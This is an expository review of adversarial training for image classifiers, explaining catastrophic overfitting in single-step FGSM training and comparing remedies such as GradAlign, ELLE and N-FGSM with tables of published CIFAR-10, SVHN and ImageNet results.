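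They trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that the gap in clean accuracy shrank as the number of images grew. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate it. Tsipras and colleagues had emphasised the opposite trend, in which adversarial training helps clean accuracy when images are scarce and hurts it when they are plentiful, though they saw the benefit mainly on MNIST. Neither set of curves extends beyond the 50,000 labelled training images, so resolving the disagreement requires a test with more data.

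Training on extra unlabelled images can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained network first labels the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on the original and extra images together. When Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap between ordinary and adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

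If this explanation is right, regularisation that improves generalisation should also help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%. Ordinary training reached 93.81% clean accuracy, so dropout recovered only a small part of the difference.

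### Multi-step methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy without extra data. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared how much an attack changes a network's class scores for different images. After PGD training, the scores changed less for images whose predicted class the attack changed than for images whose predicted class stayed the same. They conclude that adversarial training pushes too hard for constant scores on difficult images. Alternatively, these images may already have been close to the decision boundary, so a small change in scores was enough to change the predicted class.

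RPAT adds a penalty that makes the scores change evenly along the path from a clean image to its perturbed version. By default it checks the halfway point, so the scores should change by the same amount over the first half of the path as over the second.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defined boundary images as those whose prediction an attack could change with only a tenth of the usual budget. Training with weaker perturbations on these images hardly affected robustness and could raise clean accuracy, whereas weakening the perturbations on all other images badly damaged robustness. The resulting method, RAAT, uses a smaller perturbation for boundary images. It also takes two altered copies of each image, such as different crops, blends their perturbed versions, and penalises any difference between the prediction for the blend and the blend of the two clean predictions.

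Both papers added their methods to plain PGD training and to ReBAT, a stronger 2023 method that already averages the network's weights. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18, and WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger network.

| Base method and network | Addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-18 | None | 82.92% | 46.74% |
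| PGD, ResNet-18 | RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| PGD, ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| ReBAT, PreActResNet-18 | None | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT, PreActResNet-18 | RPAT | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| ReBAT, PreActResNet-18 | RAAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| ReBAT, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.25% | 54.78% |
| ReBAT, WideResNet-34-10 | RPAT | 86.76% | 54.97% |

Every addition in the table raised both clean and robust accuracy, which half-clean batches did not. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, while adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks are around ten points behind ordinarily trained ones. The improvement also depends on the base method. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to MART, a method that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images, clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44%. Some older methods keep more clean accuracy. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a 2021 combination of weight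 averaging and training on another network's predictions had 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18. Its clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of ReBAT with RAAT, but its robust accuracy was 1.8 points lower.

### More data and larger networks

Much larger gains have come from generated images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The model it lists as first on RobustBench at the time had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% under AutoAttack. The 95.76% is slightly above the 95.01% clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained network in Shafahi and colleagues' 2019 comparison.

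The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. It was trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Training used a ten-step version of TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed images.

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the number of epochs fixed. These runs used a smaller transformer and PGD-40 as the test attack.

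| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean accuracy rose by 17 points at an unchanged budget, and robust accuracy rose by about the same amount. This is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes much of the low clean accuracy in adversarial training. It does not show how much of the loss is due to robustness, because vision transformers also need a lot of data for ordinary training. The comparison has no ordinarily trained transformer, which might also gain many points from the generated images.

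A larger network and longer training also raised both clean and robust accuracy, though they mattered less than data. After 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% under AutoAttack, and a larger one reached 94.75% and 72.17%. Training the smaller network for 6,000 epochs gave 94.92% and 72.52%. Training the larger network for 10,000 epochs gave the best result.

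Even with this much data, raising the weight of the TRADES robustness penalty from 2 to 6 lowered the smaller transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

This training takes far more computation than fast adversarial training. The larger transformer processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a large group of Google's TPU chips. At that rate, 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours if an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. FGSM-RS takes about six minutes on one graphics card.

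## Why does robustness suddenly collapse, and what happens to clean accuracy then?

Catastrophic overfitting usually does not lower clean accuracy and often raises it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. High clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that a remedy for collapse works, and a sudden rise may mean that it has failed.

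### Clean accuracy after a collapse

Clean accuracy rises because the training attack stops producing difficult images. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. After that, FGSM images were about as easy to classify as clean ones, so adversarial training had in effect become ordinary training.

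The random seed alone can determine whether a network loses its robustness and ends up with higher clean accuracy. Pan ran one fast method four times, changing only the seed. The two runs that did not collapse had 79.84% and 79.28% clean accuracy. The other two reached 92.58% and 92.37%, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was below 8%.

The table compares collapsed networks with stable ones from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. The test attack is PGD-50 with ten restarts.

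| Dataset and budget | Collapsed training | Clean / robust accuracy | Stable training | Clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 85.16% / 0.02% | PGD-10 | 81.88% / 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | FGSM | 73.76% / 0.00% | PGD-10 | 60.28% / 33.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | "Free", m = 8 | 48.10% / 0.00% | PGD-10 | 60.28% / 33.24% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | FGSM-RS | 94.70% / 0.00% | PGD-10 | 84.52% / 38.32% |
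| ImageNet, 6/255 | FGSM-RS | 36.6% / 0.1% | FGSM | 51.5% / 20.6% |

Collapse coincided with lower clean accuracy in two of the five rows. In the ImageNet row, the random start seems to have caused collapse, although it usually delays it. However, that row comes from a single run of each method, and the "free" result varied by about ten points between runs.

A collapsed network is also a misleading baseline for judging how much clean accuracy a remedy loses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a remedy that exactly matched the PGD-10 result would appear to lose over three points compared with plain FGSM, which had those extra points because it had no robustness.

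### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how close a network comes to the constant gradient that makes FGSM optimal:

average over images x and random shifts η of cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and η shifts each colour value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

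During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. If the entries of the two gradients behaved like normally distributed random numbers with those correlations, their signs would agree for about 90% of colour values before the collapse and 52% afterwards. FGSM uses only the signs, so after the collapse a step computed at the clean image would be little better than chance for a nearby point.

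The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD. An untrained ResNet-18 already has an alignment of 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

After a collapse, small perturbations can do more damage than large ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) observed this reversal in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* and found that clean images had moved closer to the decision boundary. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls this pattern decision boundary distortion, in which the network resists perturbations of the maximum size but fails against smaller ones. The loss in the earlier example, which changes by δ − 10δ², follows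 the same pattern and peaks halfway to the limit.

Training with multi-step attacks can also collapse, although *SORA* (2026) notes that collapse is more common with single-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step PGD training at 16/255 averaged 9.92% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points, because only some runs collapsed.

The measured fall in alignment explains why one attack step no longer works. Low alignment also seems to be necessary for collapse, since GradAlign, a penalty that keeps alignment high, prevented collapse in their experiments. Neither finding explains why the network becomes so non-linear.

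### A collapse caused by one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the source of the non-linearity in a network small enough to inspect, with a single layer of four 3 by 3 filters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255, and its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that also amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing for the rest of training. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its level before the collapse.

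The filter disrupts the gradient through the ReLU that follows it. A filter computes one number for each small patch of the image, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so patches with negative numbers contribute nothing to the gradient. On clean images, the Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative numbers. Adding random noise made nearly half of them positive, so the gradient came from a largely different set of patches.

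If every patch has the same weight, the cosine between the gradients at the clean and noisy images is

(patches active in both) / √(patches active in the clean image × patches active in the noisy image)

For example, suppose 4 of 100 patches are active in the clean image, 50 are active in the noisy one and 2 are active in both. The cosine is 2/√200, or 0.14. A filter that is less sensitive to noise might have 50 active patches in each image, with 48 in common, for a cosine of 0.96.

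Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for collapse in deep networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, came closer by comparing a ResNet-18's internal activations on clean and attacked images. After a collapse, the attack strongly changed only a few channels (the outputs of individual filters), and they were the same ones across images. Switching them off greatly improved accuracy on attacked images and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The altered network is still not robust, because the attacks targeted the original network and a new attack could target the altered one.

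Their training experiments are better evidence that these channels matter. Penalising activation differences at one point in the network prevented collapse, though the same penalty at four other points did not. Enlarging the differences in selected channels caused a collapse at 8/255, where training was otherwise stable.

### Coverage and perturbation length

Wong and colleagues suggested that one-step training fails when its examples do not cover the whole perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then moving every value of the perturbation to either −ε or +ε, so that the network trained only on corners of the perturbation box, as it does with plain FGSM. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.48% for standard PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. Training only on corners is evidently harmless if the attack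 finds the right ones, so covering the whole budget is not what prevents collapse.

They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, since some values end well inside the budget. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, their lemma gives the mean square of the perturbation per colour value:

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

The recommended step of 10/255 with a budget of 8/255 shows where this comes from. If the gradient is positive, then in units of 1/255, 62.5% of random starts end at 8, as before, and the rest end evenly spread between 2 and 8.

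1. The values at 8 have a square of 64.
2. The values spread between 2 and 8 have a mean square of (8³ − 2³)/(3 × 6) = 28.
3. The overall mean square is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5.
4. The square root is 7.1.

The perturbation therefore has a root-mean-square length of about 7.1/255 per colour value, or 0.89ε, whereas plain FGSM always uses the full 8/255. The length falls to 6.5/255 with a step of 8/255 and rises to 8/255 with a step of 16/255, one of the settings in which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed.

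A modest reduction in length can matter because the error in FGSM's linear approximation depends on the square of the length, and that square is 21% smaller here than for plain FGSM. If this is why the random start helps, shortening the FGSM step should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255 from the clean image, with no randomness, and still tested at 8/255. All three methods in the comparison used early stopping.

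| Training | Robust accuracy (PGD-50) |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | 45.60% |

The shorter step recovered nearly all the benefit of the random start. The comparison did not include clean accuracy, so we don't know whether the two versions are equally accurate on unaltered images. Shortening the perturbation has limits. In these experiments, the random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

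However, perturbations need not be short to avoid collapse. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) starts from noise of up to 2ε, takes a full FGSM step and does not clip the result. If the direction of the step is independent of the noise, the mean square is 4ε²/3 + ε², which gives a length of about 1.53ε, or 12.2/255. These perturbations are much longer than those of FGSM-RS, yet training did not collapse.

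The two results are compatible if collapse depends on how well a straight line approximates the loss. A shorter step stays in the region where the approximation is good. Strong noise seems to enlarge that region, since de Jorge and colleagues trained with it and found no sharp peak in the loss along the FGSM direction.

### Easy features and hard ones

To find out why a network becomes non-linear, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tried to cause collapse by changing the data. They gave each class its own simple pattern and added it faintly to every image of that class:

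new image = x + β · v(y)

The pattern v(y) changes every colour value by +1 or −1, and β sets its strength. They then ran FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which it does not collapse on the original images. The result depended on how β compared with the budget:

- **β far below ε:** the network ignored the pattern, and training went as usual.
- **β far above ε:** the attack could not hide the pattern, and the network used it to classify images robustly.
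- **β close to ε:** training collapsed, and robust accuracy fell to zero.

With a pattern of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, robustness collapsed around epoch 8. Until then, the network had used both the pattern and the contents of the image. Afterwards it used only the pattern, and its accuracy on images without the pattern dropped. The curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes, ended up 100 times as high as in PGD training. In PGD training, curvature also rose steeply at first, but then levelled off.

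In a further test, they removed from each image any component that overlapped with the patterns. None of the combinations of β and ε then caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that collapse is a learning shortcut. To be robust, the network has to combine easy features with harder ones, and it becomes more non-linear to do so. This non-linearity makes FGSM ineffective, so training no longer requires the harder features and the network stops using them.

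These experiments change the data directly, so they are strong evidence that features can cause collapse. It is less certain that the same process operates in unmodified images, where nobody can separate easy from hard features so cleanly, although curvature does follow a similar course on the original CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail from the images also prevented collapse at 8/255, raising robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0% while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.1%. PGD training had 80.9% clean accuracy on the original images, so filtering lost little clean accuracy that a robust network would have kept. At 16/255, filtering did not help.

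*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that networks lose features when they collapse, in this case features that several classes share. A score for the use of these features dropped sharply along with robust accuracy. This fits the shortcut explanation, but it does not show whether losing the features caused the drop in robust accuracy or resulted from it.

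### A flat path through weight space

Pan asked why further training does not repair the damage. Alongside the current weights, he saved their running average, which changes more slowly and was still robust just after the collapse. He then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

weights(t) = average + t × (current − average), with t from 0 to 1

At each point along the line, he recomputed the FGSM attack and measured the training loss and the robust accuracy under PGD-10. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout. On the six lines that ended at collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with most of the drop after t = 0.6. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the robust ones.

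Gradient descent moves weights only in directions that change the training loss. If the loss is almost flat between the robust and the collapsed weights, training is unlikely to return to the robust ones. To fix this, Pan resets the weights to their average when robustness drops.

Part of the flatness may come from the loss function. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to leave some probability on the wrong classes. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect network, while uniform guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5% change in the loss is therefore more than 7.5% of the possible range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which accuracy under FGSM doubled, also suggests that collapse can make the training task considerably easier. Repeating the measurement without label smoothing would be useful.

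A flat loss explains why the weights do not come back, but not what moves them in the first place. In his informal argument, Pan assumes that they drift randomly, so the movement would largely cancel out in the running average. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM, where the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too.

Pan also found a brief warning of the collapse, as the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. The fall took about 75 batches, and images the network had classified with the smallest margin tended to fail first. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the network failed against PGD-10, so a check for collapse that uses too few steps could miss it.

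### The comparison with backdoors

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interprets collapse as a weak form of a technique related to backdoor attacks. A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to respond to it. The related technique adds patterns to every training image and keeps the correct labels. The network learns to recognise the patterns and then does badly on clean images, which lack them. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation may carry label information that the network can learn to use.

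Some of their results fit this idea well. After FGSM-RS training collapsed at 16/255 on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 classified 39.40% of clean images correctly but 47.41% of images altered by FGSM, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. On CIFAR-10, though, accuracy was higher on clean images (80.80%) than on altered ones (76.62%).

They also kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled it. This prevented collapse in FGSM-RS training at 16/255:

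| Dataset | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 80.80% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 73.34% | 33.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 39.40% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 48.70% | 16.57% |

The CIFAR-100 result may explain why collapse sometimes lowers clean accuracy. If a network depends heavily on a signal in the perturbation, it will do worse on images without that signal. In the experiments with deliberately added patterns, clean accuracy was nearly normal when the patterns were weak and fell as they became stronger.

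Methods for removing backdoors also helped. One epoch of training on clean images made collapsed networks robust again, though collapse tended to recur when fast adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks contained weights far from their layer's average, and penalising these outliers kept training stable.

These interventions stopped collapse, but the proposed trigger is an interpretation of why they worked. Penalties with quite different rationales, including one on gradient alignment and one on activation differences, have also prevented collapse, so a penalty's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

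### Where the explanations disagree

Most of these explanations can be true together. For example, a network could learn a shortcut that makes its loss non-linear, which would defeat FGSM, and a flat training loss could then keep it from recovering. But the explanations conflict on some points.

Studies disagree on whether a small part of the network is responsible for the collapse. Zhao and colleagues (2024) traced it to a few channels, but Pan found that the changed weights were spread widely. Pan restored the most-changed groups of weights, which accounted for 20% of the total change, to their values before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. The two findings may be compatible, since many small weight changes could act through a few channels, but nobody has made both measurements on the same network.

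The other is what the perturbations contain after a collapse. If they act as triggers, they should differ clearly between classes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations became noisy and stopped matching the class patterns in the images, even though the network relied on those patterns. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the perturbations of different classes overlapped after a collapse, whereas those of a stable network were easy to tell apart. They respond that the trigger is only a small component hidden among features that do not distinguish the classes. A direct test would add each class's average perturbation to clean images of other classes and check whether the collapsed network's predictions change accordingly.

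## Can a smoother loss surface or added noise prevent the collapse?

Smoothing the loss surface and adding noise both prevent the collapse in most of the settings tested, including budgets at which FGSM-RS fails. GradAlign, the penalty that keeps input gradients aligned, allowed Andriushchenko and Flammarion to train with one attack step at budgets up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower. A faster penalty called ELLE, and two methods that add strong noise to the images, have since given similar accuracy with little or no extra training time. At 8/255, where FGSM-RS still works on CIFAR-10, GradAlign and the noise methods give three to four points less clean accuracy than FGSM-RS but two to three points more robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is close to that of PGD-10 training.

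### The GradAlign penalty

GradAlign adds one term to the loss of FGSM training:

loss at the FGSM image + λ · [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

The cosine measures gradient alignment as before, and η is again a random shift within the budget. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way.

For example, suppose the gradient at the clean image is (−2, 1). If the gradient at the shifted image is (−1, 2), the cosine is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. The signs agree, so FGSM would take the same step from either point. If the second gradient is instead (2, 1), the cosine is −0.6, the penalty is 1.6, and the first component has the opposite sign. Doubling the length of either gradient doesn't change the penalty, because the cosine depends only on direction.

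Older penalties also depend on the gradient's length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined two of them with FGSM training. One penalises the squared length of the gradient, and the other, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and the FGSM image. At 8/255 both penalties and GradAlign prevented collapse, with GradAlign giving slightly higher clean and robust accuracy. At 16/255 the length penalty became unstable. CURE gave higher clean accuracy than GradAlign (62.39% against 58.46%) but lower robust accuracy (25.38% against 28.88%).

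GradAlign's penalty keeps the FGSM step accurate, but the network still has to train on FGSM images to become robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the penalty without these images, robustness hardly improved.

The slowdown comes from double backpropagation. GradAlign's penalty is computed from input gradients, so evaluating it already takes a backward pass. Updating the weights then requires differentiating through that pass. For example, with a single weight w and the loss (wx)², the input gradient is 2w²x, and the weight update needs its derivative with respect to w, 4wx.

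Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured an even larger slowdown in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. GradAlign took about eight times as long as ordinary training, compared with two times for FGSM and eleven times for PGD-10. It therefore takes only about a quarter less time than the multi-step training it is meant to replace.

### GradAlign's accuracy

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds for each. Up to 6/255, all the methods they compared had similar robust accuracy. GradAlign did not collapse at any budget, whereas FGSM-RS failed above 9/255.

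Early stopping gives FGSM-RS some robustness at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255, FGSM-RS reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training with the same stopping rule. Early stopping also often lowered clean accuracy substantially, as it had for Wong and colleagues.

The table shows results without early stopping. The test attack is PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50) |
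|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| 8/255 | FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% |
| 8/255 | PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% |
| 8/255 | PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% |
| 16/255 | FGSM-RS | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| 16/255 | FGSM with GradAlign | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| 16/255 | PGD-2 | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| 16/255 | PGD-2 with GradAlign | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| 16/255 | PGD-10 | 60.28% | 33.24% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe GradAlign's clean accuracy as the same as PGD-10's. This is roughly right, since it was 0.9 points lower at 8/255 and 1.8 points lower at 16/255. The two methods differ more in robustness. On SVHN at 12/255, GradAlign's clean accuracy was four points higher than PGD-10's (88.54% vs. 84.52%), but its robust accuracy was 14 points lower (24.04% vs. 38.32%).

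At 8/255, PGD-2 is a better choice than GradAlign. It had higher clean and robust accuracy, and it needs only three gradient passes per batch, compared with two for FGSM. GradAlign is more useful at budgets where PGD-2 also collapses. On ImageNet, GradAlign made little difference because plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255 in these experiments. At 4/255, FGSM had 56.9% clean and 30.6% robust accuracy without GradAlign, and 57.8% and 30.5% with it.

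The weight λ needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255, but they chose these values using the test images, which may slightly inflate the results. At 16/255, any weight from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. Some runs collapsed with smaller weights, and larger weights slowly reduced robustness.

These settings do not always work in other experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 8/255 in runs of up to 200 epochs, but de Jorge and colleagues found that a weight of 0.2 failed on a different long schedule, and they raised it to 0.632. They also tried GradAlign on SVHN with WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, and found no competitive setting at budgets of 6/255 or more. Many of those runs produced a network whose output was nearly the same for every image.

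### ELLE: checking for a straight line

Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that someone would find a penalty with the same effect and no double backpropagation. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, built one from the definition of linearity. If a function is linear between two points, its value at any point between them is a weighted average of its values at the ends. For each training image x, ELLE does the following:

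1. Pick two random points, a and b, within the budget around x.
2. Pick a random number t between 0 and 1, and form the point c = (1 − t)a + tb.
3. Compute the gap, ℓ(c) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b).
4. Add λ times the squared gap to the FGSM training loss.

In the earlier example, the loss changes by δ − 10δ². Let a be at δ = 0, b at δ = 0.1 and t = ½. The change is zero at both ends, so a straight line between them would also give zero halfway. The actual change at δ = 0.05 is 0.025, so the gap is 0.025.

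For a smooth loss, the gap is approximately −t(1 − t)/2 times the second derivative along the line from a to b. In the example, that derivative is −20 × 0.1² = −0.2, and −0.125 × −0.2 again gives 0.025. ELLE therefore penalises curvature without computing second derivatives. It needs three extra forward passes and an ordinary backward pass, and the three extra points per image take additional memory. In one comparison, FGSM training took 5.06 minutes, ELLE 6.29 and GradAlign 15.89.

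The same error can also be used to detect the collapse, because during plain FGSM training it jumped when accuracy under PGD-20 fell. Before the collapse, training was healthy even though the error was already ten times as large as with ELLE, so a constant penalty may be stronger than necessary. The variant ELLE-A starts with λ = 0 and raises λ to its maximum whenever the error is more than two standard deviations above its past average. After each step without such a spike, it shrinks λ by a fixed factor.

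The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test.

| Training | Clean / robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean / robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 80.50% / 44.66% | 44.35% / 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% / 42.78% | 59.73% / 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% / 44.32% | 59.21% / 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 79.11% / 46.95% | 59.64% / 24.77% |

At 8/255, ELLE-A is slightly behind GradAlign on both measures. Its reported 15-point lead in clean accuracy at 16/255 is misleading, because GradAlign's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points in this experiment, and other groups got between 58% and 62% with GradAlign at the same budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that GradAlign should be able to match their method at large budgets, but they could not find suitable settings.

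ELLE needs a large regularisation coefficient because the squared gap is tiny. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 5,000 in one CIFAR-10 experiment. *SORA* uses 1,000 and warns that too high a value can make the network's weights overflow.

Networks can also become locally linear without such a penalty. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured ELLE's error on 10,000 ImageNet images. The average error was about 430 times lower for a network trained with three-step PGD than for one trained normally.

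### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues prevented collapse without any penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, does the following for each image x:

```
η = random noise, each value uniform in [−2ε, 2ε]
g = gradient of the loss at x + η, with respect to the input
δ = η + ε · sign(g)
update the weights θ using the loss at x + δ
```

The noise is twice as wide as in FGSM-RS, and the step is ε instead of 1.25ε. The method doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget, so with ε = 8/255 a colour value can change by up to 24/255.

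De Jorge and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as data augmentation, the common practice of training on varied copies of each image. They therefore count the noisy image as the training image and apply the budget only to the attack that starts from it.

Clipping would cancel much of the attack. Suppose the budget is 8, in units of 1/255, and the gradient for one colour value is positive. A quarter of the possible noise values are above +8. Clipping reduces these to +8 whether or not the attack takes its step. In the experiments, clipping made the perturbations more like pure noise and lowered robust accuracy, with larger drops for stronger noise.

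N-FGSM needs two gradient passes per batch, the same as plain FGSM, and uses about a third as much compute as GradAlign. The table compares clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each model's robust accuracy measured under PGD-50 at the perturbation budget used to train that model.

| Budget | N-FGSM | GradAlign | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.44% / 67.09% | 88.76% / 67.13% | 88.34% / 68.29% |
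| 8/255 | 80.58% / 48.12% | 81.90% / 48.14% | 80.71% / 51.33% |
| 12/255 | 71.46% / 36.43% | 73.29% / 34.51% | 71.24% / 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 63.18% / 27.67% | 61.30% / 26.64% | 62.11% / 32.22% |

N-FGSM is three times as fast as GradAlign. At 8/255, its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower and its robust accuracy was the same. At 12/255, its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower and its robust accuracy was 1.9 points higher, and at 16/255 both were higher. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM had slightly higher robust accuracy than GradAlign at all three budgets. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where FGSM-RS collapsed, N-FGSM had 54.90% clean and 26.46% robust accuracy, compared with 56.53% and 25.80% for GradAlign.

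N-FGSM also worked on VGG-16, an older network without ResNet's shortcuts. It remained stable up to 16/255, while plain FGSM collapsed at 10/255.

On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 6/255, N-FGSM had 47.70% clean and 17.12% robust accuracy, and FGSM-RS had 47.67% and 16.49%. Plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse at this budget. The two groups prepared the images differently, and it is unclear whether this or chance explains the disagreement.

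### Noise width and step size

De Jorge and colleagues varied the width of the noise and the size of the attack step separately, again on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-50.

| Noise | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4/255 | 85.52% / 44.14% | 81.54% / 47.93% | 82.81% / 0.00% |
| up to 8/255 | 85.03% / 44.44% | 81.57% / 48.16% | 77.32% / 49.68% |
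| up to 16/255 | 84.49% / 44.44% | 80.58% / 48.12% | 76.49% / 49.77% |

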